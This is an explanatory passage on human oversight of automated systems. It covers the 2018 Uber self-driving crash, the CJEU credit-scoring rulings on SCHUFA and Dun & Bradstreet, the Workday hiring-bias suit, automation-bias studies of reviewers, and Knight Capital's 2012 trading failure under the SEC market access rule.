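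Once the second was up, the car would brake as hard as its braking limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the braking limit, but it had only 1.2 seconds before impact. The software therefore classed the collision as unavoidable, waited out its one-second delay and sounded the alert with 0.2 seconds left. A car at 40 mph travels about 12 feet in that time.

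Uber had left emergency braking to Vasquez, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. An alert then, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have come too late, since the car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop from 44 mph. A useful warning would have had to come earlier, when the software still predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path. The design therefore depended on the operator spotting the danger without help.

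### The safeguards Uber gave up

A prototype will make mistakes, so its safety depends on what else can catch them. The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had both switch off whenever its own system was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from two systems.

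Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, supplied better evidence by recreating the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Volvo's system would have provided an independent check on Uber's, since it had its own way of detecting hazards. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, so the obstacles to running both systems together could be overcome.

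Uber also cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Until autumn 2017, one watched the road while the other sat in the passenger seat and noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler and combined the two jobs, which let it put more cars on the road. The remaining operator had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

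A camera recorded the operator on every trip, but supervisors seldom watched the footage unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Finding that many violations with so few checks should have worried Uber's managers. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash.

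Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. One person was therefore responsible both for keeping the tests running and for judging whether they were safe.

Arizona required very little of companies testing self-driving cars. Seventeen days before the crash, its governor signed an order that made companies testing cars with nobody inside confirm in writing, among other things, that a car could reach a reasonably safe state on its own if its system failed. Uber did not have to do this because Vasquez was on board.

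### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes or so. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. According to a video service's records, her account streamed a television show throughout the trip.

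She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If so, Uber's own messaging program distracted her, and the company bears more of the blame. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone distracted her. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking or steering in time to prevent the crash.

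But it is hard to stay attentive to a machine that works. The longer people watch for rare events, the less likely they are to notice them, an effect psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Railways have tried to counter it by making drivers press a pedal or acknowledge a signal at intervals. As *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) explains, drivers learn to respond automatically, so they can pass the check while paying little attention to the track. Uber told its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. That posture lets a person act sooner, but it doesn't show whether they are paying attention.

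People are worse at detecting failures in automated systems that fail less often. Research on *automation complacency*, which means watching an automated system too little because it seldom goes wrong, covers air traffic control, aviation accidents and simulated industrial plants. Studies cited in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that even ordinary driver-assistance systems lead people to watch the road less. Vasquez had completed the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought that Uber's management had also grown complacent and had dropped the second operator because the tests were going so well.

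These findings concern people who watch a system continuously. Approving machine outputs one at a time, such as credit scores, is a different task with its own difficulties.

The research explains much of Vasquez's behaviour, but not all of it. She began streaming a television show at 9.16, a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention had not had time to fade on that trip. Months of uneventful driving may well have made the show seem harmless, but she chose to play it knowing that Uber banned phone use at the wheel.

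### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

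A commentator argues on their website, Visual Expert, that this conclusion contradicts the investigators' own account of how badly people supervise self-driving cars. The criticism is partly right. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but the test evidence suggests that Volvo's braking would probably have prevented it too. The agency does not assign blame, so readers can infer little about who was more to blame from its calling one of these the probable cause and the other a contributing factor. Federal law also bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), the agency's chairman at the time described the crash as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first.

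The criminal case pursued only one of those decisions. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the file to Yavapai County. The chief prosecutor there, Polk (2019), wrote on 4 March that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons in her letter. She recommended that police obtain an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and returned the case to Maricopa. The NTSB did not adopt its findings on Uber's safety culture until November.

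Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation, due to end in July 2026. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that once Uber put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time. Under the plea, the offence was an "undesignated" felony, which the court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

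Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, Fortune (2019) reported. Because of the settlement and the guilty plea, there was no trial to decide how to divide the fault between Vasquez and the company. A jury later had to divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer in a case about Tesla's Autopilot.

### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame and so protect the technology's reputation, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. She developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Early coverage of both focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the plant's misleading instruments and the aircraft's iced-up speed sensors.

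Elish also describes a case where no crumple zone formed. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. Patients' reports of pain were the technician's only sign of a malfunction, and months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer before the press covered the accidents. Based on this contrast, Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, while the causes are still unclear.

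Tempe fits that pattern. Within days, the city's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver could face charges. Police released video of Vasquez looking down, and news coverage shifted towards her. Elish wrote before the final NTSB report, and the criminal case then went much as she had feared. Porter and colleagues cite Vasquez's sentence as an example of someone becoming a "liability sink", their term for the nearest human who bears the legal consequences of a wider failure.

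A prosecutor told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only," and the argument was a good one. Vasquez had trained for three weeks, passed the tests and accepted the duty to watch the road. She had a clear view and a working brake pedal. She also had a few seconds to respond but was not looking, which weakens the doubt raised in the Arizona State Law Journal article about whether anyone could reasonably respond instantly. She deserves some blame under the conditions that Porter and colleagues set out, because she helped cause the death, could have acted otherwise and could have foreseen the danger. Elish's term, which describes someone blamed for a system they barely controlled, does not quite fit her.

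The technology also came out looking flawed, whereas in Elish's account it looks faultless. The NTSB described the software's failures in detail, and Arizona's governor barred Uber from further testing in the state.

Her argument is much stronger when applied to the people missing from court, who approved the one-second pause, agreed to switch off Volvo's braking, and decided that one operator was enough. They had months to consider these decisions, far longer than the seconds Vasquez had. *What's my role?* (2024), which models responsibility for the crash, finds Vasquez blameworthy for the poor monitoring and Uber morally responsible for its safety culture. It treats Uber as a single institution, though, because there is no information about which individuals there did what. This does not suggest a responsibility gap, since several people probably had enough knowledge and control to share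 the blame, although the law never identified them.

Elish's case would be complete if Vasquez had put her phone away and, just as Herzberg reached the lane, glanced at the tablet to log a stopped school bus, as her instructions allowed. She would have been doing her job, the software would have failed in the same way, and she would still have been the person at the wheel. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds a similar arrangement in hospitals, where a nurse who must check a medical chatbot's advice takes the blame for missing its mistake.

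### Testing and driverless cars since 2018

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two employees in each car. Volvo's braking stayed on, and a new camera sounded a chime if the person driving looked away for several seconds. Uber also removed action suppression, let the car brake hard to soften an impact, and kept an object's tracking history when its label changed. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its whole self-driving division to Aurora, a developer of self-driving vehicles.

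As of 2026, companies carry paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened such a service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Remote staff can advise a car when its software requests help, but they do not watch the road constantly, so the service does not rely on the vigilance Uber expected of Vasquez.

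Where cars have had no operator on board, regulators have had to deal with the company. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

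The NTSB complained in 2019 that the federal road-safety regulator had no way to evaluate an automated driving system and only invited companies to submit safety reports. Since 2021 the regulator has required companies to report certain crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes two tests for the cars themselves, a "Driver Licensing Test" and a "Driving Intelligence Test", and describes trials at a University of Michigan track. To catch the fault in Uber's software, a test would have needed to include someone pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

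## When a score counts as the decision: the SCHUFA ruling

Uber wrote the software in the Tempe car, operated the car and employed the person behind the wheel. Credit decisions usually involve two companies, and each can say that the other decided. In a German case that reached the EU's highest court, a bank refused a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. The applicant, called OQ in the court papers, then tried to find out how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

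A SCHUFA score is a percentage that estimates how likely a person is to meet payment commitments. The agency places the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has. Scoring belongs to the cognition link in the seven-link scheme, since the score describes the applicant but does not include a judgment about whether anyone should lend to them. The bank adds the policy, such as a minimum score, and only the bank has the authority to make the loan.

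OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms. It would not list the factors it had used or their weights, which it treated as trade secrets, and it argued that it only supplied information to business customers, who made the decisions themselves. The bank had refused the loan, but a lender normally receives only the score and cannot explain how it was calculated. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse and, when it declined to act against SCHUFA, took the authority to court in Wiesbaden. The Wiesbaden judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself a decision.

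### Why the Court treated scoring as deciding

The question mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person doesn't object. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

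In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the CJEU held that SCHUFA's scoring could fall under this prohibition. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score by machine. The remaining condition was harder to meet, because SCHUFA itself does not refuse anyone a loan. On this point, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse consumers a loan in almost all cases when their score is insufficient. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract.

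According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, a score counts as the decision if it makes the person ineligible in practice, even if it does not trigger the refusal automatically.

The CJEU also considered what would happen if SCHUFA were right and only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic involved. OQ could not demand this from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision, and might demand it from the bank, but the bank would not have it. The bank might also avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal, leaving nobody bound by its limits on automated decisions. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection and chose the reading that closed it.

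A reasonable objection to the ruling is that it merges estimating a risk with deciding what to do about it. The bank chooses the minimum score, so two banks can receive the same score and reach opposite conclusions about the same person. The ruling also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on what its customers do after it has supplied the score. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers consider the score important but not usually decisive on its own. If that is true of a particular lender, the agency may fall outside Article 22 for that lender's applicants, and applicants can hardly know which lenders those are.

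The objection shows that the ruling fits the seven links awkwardly, but the alternative was worse for the applicant. The ruling also doesn't excuse the bank. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, not just the lender, must now comply with Article 22. In terms of role responsibility, this puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how the calculation works.

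The CJEU did not ban scoring, and it set no percentage at which a lender starts to draw "strongly" on a score. A law can authorise automated decisions if it protects the people affected. Germany had a provision on credit scores, Section 31 of its Federal Data Protection Act, but the CJEU seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR and left the Wiesbaden court to decide.

The reasoning extends beyond credit. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies to AI systems that prepare decisions for others, according to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*. A program that ranks prospective tenants, for example, could be in the same position as SCHUFA if the landlord rarely looks below the top of the list.

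### What the agency has to explain

The SCHUFA ruling established that a credit agency may have to explain its score, but left open how much it must reveal. The CJEU answered that question in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused CK a contract worth €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), she was puzzled because her credit score was good. The Austrian authorities told the agency to explain its assessment, and the dispute was then about whether the information it had sent her was enough.

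The CJEU held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The agency need not hand over the algorithm, and doing so would not suffice, because most people could not understand a page of formulas. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A useful explanation to a rejected customer might be that she would have passed if the agency had not recorded two changes of address in the past year. She could then point out that the evidence was wrong if she had moved only once, or otherwise argue that moving house is a poor reason to refuse someone a €10 contract.

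The word "actually" matters in CK's case. The information she had received pointed to good credit, but the phone company had refused her on the ground that her credit was poor. An explanation that doesn't match the result can't describe how the agency reached it. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the right is meant to enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, which takes more information than SCHUFA gave OQ.

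Trade secrets may still keep an applicant from seeing the full calculation. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, where it would expose a business secret, but the CJEU rejected that general exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the secret against the person's right of access in each case.

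### Has the EU changed Article 22?

As of early December 2026, the EU has not changed the GDPR rule on automated decisions. The European Commission proposed a rewrite in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Lawmakers adopted the AI part of the package on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, but the GDPR part is still a proposal. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the two institutions can begin negotiating only after that.

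The Commission's version would permit automated decisions under certain conditions, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would weaken Article 22's protection. The Commission also wants to let a company call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a bank that employs credit officers will struggle to argue that it needs a machine to refuse a loan. In February, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to clarify the changes to make them legally sound (EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*).

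In April the Council's presidency restored the prohibition in its note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), but kept the looser test of necessity for the contract exception in the accompanying recital. A June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), did the same. If that becomes law, banks will find it easier to automate refusals, but applicants will still be able to ask for a human to intervene. Neither the Commission nor the Council proposed a narrower definition of "decision", so the SCHUFA ruling would probably survive.

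### The same argument in an American court

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' recruitment sites that ran on Workday software. He was rejected every time, once at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

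Workday's defence resembles SCHUFA's. The company told The Spokesman-Review that its AI recruiting tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control (*AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*). US anti-discrimination laws apply to employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated to it a job they traditionally did themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's own criteria from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. At that stage of the case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling means only that Workday may be liable.

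Lin also dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally. The surviving claims allege *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. *Job Applicants Seek Class Certification In Mobley v. Workday AI Bias Suit*, by lawyers at Duane Morris, explains that President Trump restricted federal agencies' use of this theory in 2025 but that private plaintiffs can still rely on it.

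In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss the remaining discrimination claims (Sellers (2026), *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). In September the plaintiffs asked to proceed as a class on age, sex, disability and race (Hoff (2026), *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). They argue that Workday applied a common screening logic across its customers, so one trial can settle whether it was unfair. On 10 November Workday asked the court not to let the applicants proceed as a group, arguing that they could not show the tools had been used against them in the same way (Hoff (2026), *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

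Workday's argument about differing customers would also matter in Europe, where whether a score counts as a decision depends on how strongly each recipient draws on it. But the remedies differ. An applicant in OQ's position can ask for an explanation without alleging discrimination, while Mobley's side has to prove a pattern across many applicants, most of whom never learned how the software had ranked them. If Mobley's side wins, however, a very large group could receive compensation.

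### When a human signs

Both companies say a person at the customer's end makes the final choice, and often one does. EU data protection authorities advised in guidelines adopted in 2018, before the SCHUFA case, that a company cannot escape Article 22 by adding a token human step. They said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

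Courts have applied a similar standard. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined how Uber had shut drivers out of its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown the review was much more than symbolic. For instance, Uber had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers had.

Some human approval is too quick to count as judgment. The American news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had flagged claims where the test did not match the diagnosis according to a list, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna said the process covered mostly cheap, routine tests and sped up payment to doctors. That may be so, but a doctor can't open a patient's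 file in 1.2 seconds. In terms of the seven links, the doctors supplied the authority, while the judgment came from the program and its list.

Cases where the reviewer has enough time are harder to assess. A reviewer who agrees with the software 98% of the time may be lazy, or the software may be right 98% of the time. Suppose a bank's system gets five refusals in every 100 wrong. A careless reviewer upholds all 100 and a perfect one upholds 95, so they differ only on those five files. Experimenters can tell the two apart by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

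In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the images. When it was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 45%.

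Training people about AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half received sound advice throughout and scored 85% on average, while the others received advice with deliberate errors in three cases and scored 73%. The sample is small, but the doctors given flawed advice did worse even though they knew that such systems make mistakes and were free to ignore the advice.

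The closest experiment to Mobley's situation is *No Thoughts Just AI* by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025). They had 528 people choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI system that was either neutral or biased towards candidates of a particular race. People who worked without AI, or with the neutral system, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. People who worked with a biased system favoured the same group as the system in up to 90% of cases. Taking an implicit bias test beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The participants were not recruiters filling their own vacancies, so the 90% figure may not carry over to real hiring. The result still weakens the claim that a human choice at the end makes a biased recommendation harmless.

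Real reviewers could do better or worse than the people in these studies. The experimenters planted errors in about a quarter of the mammograms and in half of the written cases that one group of doctors diagnosed. A working system makes mistakes less often, which gives reviewers fewer reasons to stay suspicious. But a loan officer or doctor at work may know the customer or patient, and can be held accountable for a mistake.

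One study of real decisions is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores calls about suspected child neglect or abuse, and call workers decide whether to send an investigator. A technical fault caused the program to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told the workers which scores were faulty. Human review therefore caught some errors that the program could not have detected in its own output.

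### What a reviewer needs

The Allegheny workers had information that the score did not contain, because they knew what the caller alleged and could look up the family's history. A bank employee who receives only "SCHUFA score: insufficient" has nothing to compare it with and can only confirm that the number is below the minimum, which a program could also do. To validate the refusal, the employee would need something like the applicant's payslips, the entries behind the score and the applicant's account of any old debt. The explanation the CJEU required in CK's case is meant for the person refused, but a reviewer could use it too.

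A credit officer who must clear 200 applications in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, including the ones that need a phone call, which leaves little time to read the information provided. Overriding the system usually takes longer than agreeing with it, and this affects what people do. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bank that requires a written justification for each override, but none for agreement, creates the same incentive. It could ask for a short reason in both cases.

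The mammography results show why reviewers need competence in the task itself. Courses about AI did not protect the doctors in Pakistan. Attitude seems to matter too, since participants in the labelling experiment who were sceptical of AI detected more errors than those who favoured it. But a reviewer who distrusts every recommendation will also reject good ones, including recommendations to grant a loan.

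Reviewers need the power to refuse in practice as well as in their job description. The call workers in Allegheny could override the program, but only with a supervisor's agreement. If a manager questions every override and no approvals, staff will learn that approving is safer. An employer can test its reviewers by mixing a few files with known errors into their normal work and counting how many they catch. If they catch almost none, the software is making the decisions, even if people sign them. The GDPR already gives companies a reason to run this test, because they may have to show that human involvement was real. The EU's AI Act adds oversight duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring.

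A good reviewer with all of this can still miss discrimination. In the hiring experiment, the candidates of different races were equally qualified, so any single choice was defensible and the bias was visible only across many choices. A recruiter who reads one application at a time cannot notice it, so someone must compare outcomes for whole groups of applicants. Workday says that it tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but an employer that adds its own criteria, or reads only the top of the list, can produce a disparity that the vendor's tests would not detect.

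## Checks outside the trading program: Knight Capital and the market access rule

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered. The software made about 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to review. Only other software could check trades at that speed, and US law already required Knight to have such software.

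The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### An old function on one server

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer order, or parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges.

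The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new scheme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new router code for it. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg originally relied on a counter to stop it once a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

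Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one of them. No colleague checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the parent orders as complete but did not pass this on to the router. The error was a much larger version of the doubled refund, in which the shop's payment software sent £180 twice.

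In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies and would have to buy them back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

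Knight had a chance to prevent this. Starting at 8.01 that morning, before the market opened at 9.30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, engineers looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still held Power Peg, so they began malfunctioning in the same way.

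### What the market access rule requires

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and Knight had to comply with most of it from July 2011. At the time, some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's identity, with no checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, cites an estimate that this "naked" access made up 38% of daily US share trading. It gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

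The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to reject:

- orders that would take a customer over its credit limit, or the broker over its own capital limit;
- orders whose price or size is outside reasonable bounds, whether singly or over a short period;
- orders that look like duplicates.

Brokers must also block orders for securities that a customer may not trade, and restrict who can use the trading system. For electronic orders, the checks have to run automatically before an order reaches the exchange.

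The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may buy the software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer, and only the broker may decide to change the settings. A hedge fund cannot supply the program that checks its own orders, because it would, in the SEC's words, "be policing itself". A broker may assign some regulatory checks to another registered broker that knows the customer better, but it remains responsible for them.

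In terms of the seven links, the trading program makes the judgment about what to buy, and a separate control validates the order. For example, the control can compare the order's price with the market quote, which the trading program did not produce. This would catch a typing error such as an order for 2 shares at $2,000 instead of 2,000 shares at $2. The control does not assess whether the purchase is a good idea, so it would allow a foolish investment at a normal price.

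The separation is weaker when a broker trades with its own money. The rule still applies, but it does not require the control and the trading program to come from different teams.

Under the market access rule, the broker is responsible for every trade under its identity, whoever sent the order. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

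### When every order passes and the total is wrong

A control that looks at each order separately can miss a serious error. Suppose a broker sets these limits for a trading program:

- no order above $250,000;
- no price more than 5% away from the market price;
- no two identical orders within one second;
- no more than $5 million of exposure in total, counting purchases and sales alike.

The program malfunctions and sends 60 orders, each to buy $200,000 of shares in a different company at the market price. Every order passes the checks on size, price and duplicates, but together they come to $12 million. If the control keeps a running total, it accepts the first 25 orders, which add up to $5 million, and rejects the rest.

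The result depends on what the control counts. Suppose it counts only completed trades, and the exchange has completed 24 by the time the program sends its last order. The total is then $4.8 million, so the control lets all 60 orders through. If the exchange then completes the other 36, the broker has $12 million of shares. This is why the SEC told brokers to count each order when they enter it, and rejected a proposal to count only completed trades.

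Some trading strategies send many orders that never lead to a trade, so the SEC lets brokers count an order at less than its full value if a reliable model supports the discount. If only 40% of such orders usually go through, the broker could count each one as $80,000. All 60 would then fit under the limit, but on an unusual day all 60 could go through. A broker that uses such a model has to keep checking the model's accuracy.

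The sequence of the checks matters too. Suppose the running total is $4.6 million and someone enters a $300,000 order by mistake. If the control adds the order to the total before testing its size, the total becomes $4.9 million. The size check then rejects the order, but unless the control also subtracts it from the total, it will wrongly refuse the next valid order for $200,000. Simultaneous orders can instead push the total over the limit. If two $200,000 orders arrive when the total is $4.8 million, and the control compares both with that figure before adding either, it accepts both and the total reaches $5.2 million. To prevent this, the control has to compare and add in a single step.

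Brokers that use several exchanges need a total limit that covers all of them. The SEC's explanation of the rule gives the example of a customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges. The broker can set a limit of $200,000 at each exchange, but it cannot then raise one of these limits even if the customer has not used the others. After the Knight case, SEC staff added in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker with separate control systems for different exchanges must coordinate them.

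A control counts only the orders that pass through it. Suppose a control placed before the router counts one parent order for $200,000. If the router then sends that order 40 times, the market receives $8 million of orders, but the control's total is still $200,000. Knight's failure was similar because its router repeatedly sent orders that a control before it would not have counted.

### Why the rule did not stop Knight

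Brokers must follow the rule, but they largely decide for themselves whether they comply. Knight's compliance department consulted business and technology staff in 2011, and they concluded that the firm's controls satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, which could not show that one was missing. According to the SEC, they did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

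Most of Knight's checks came before orders reached the router. Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have exposed the repeated child orders. Knight limited how far an order's price could be from the best market price, but the limit did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

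Knight also had no automatic limit on its total exposure. The unexplained trades collected in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit could have ended the error almost at once. A stop might also have interrupted legitimate trading, because Knight used the account for other purposes. But Knight knew how to build automatic stops, because it already had them for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

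The company relied instead on people watching a screen. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades happened. It sent no automatic alerts about the company's exposure, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the growing position when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from. Knight had given them no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

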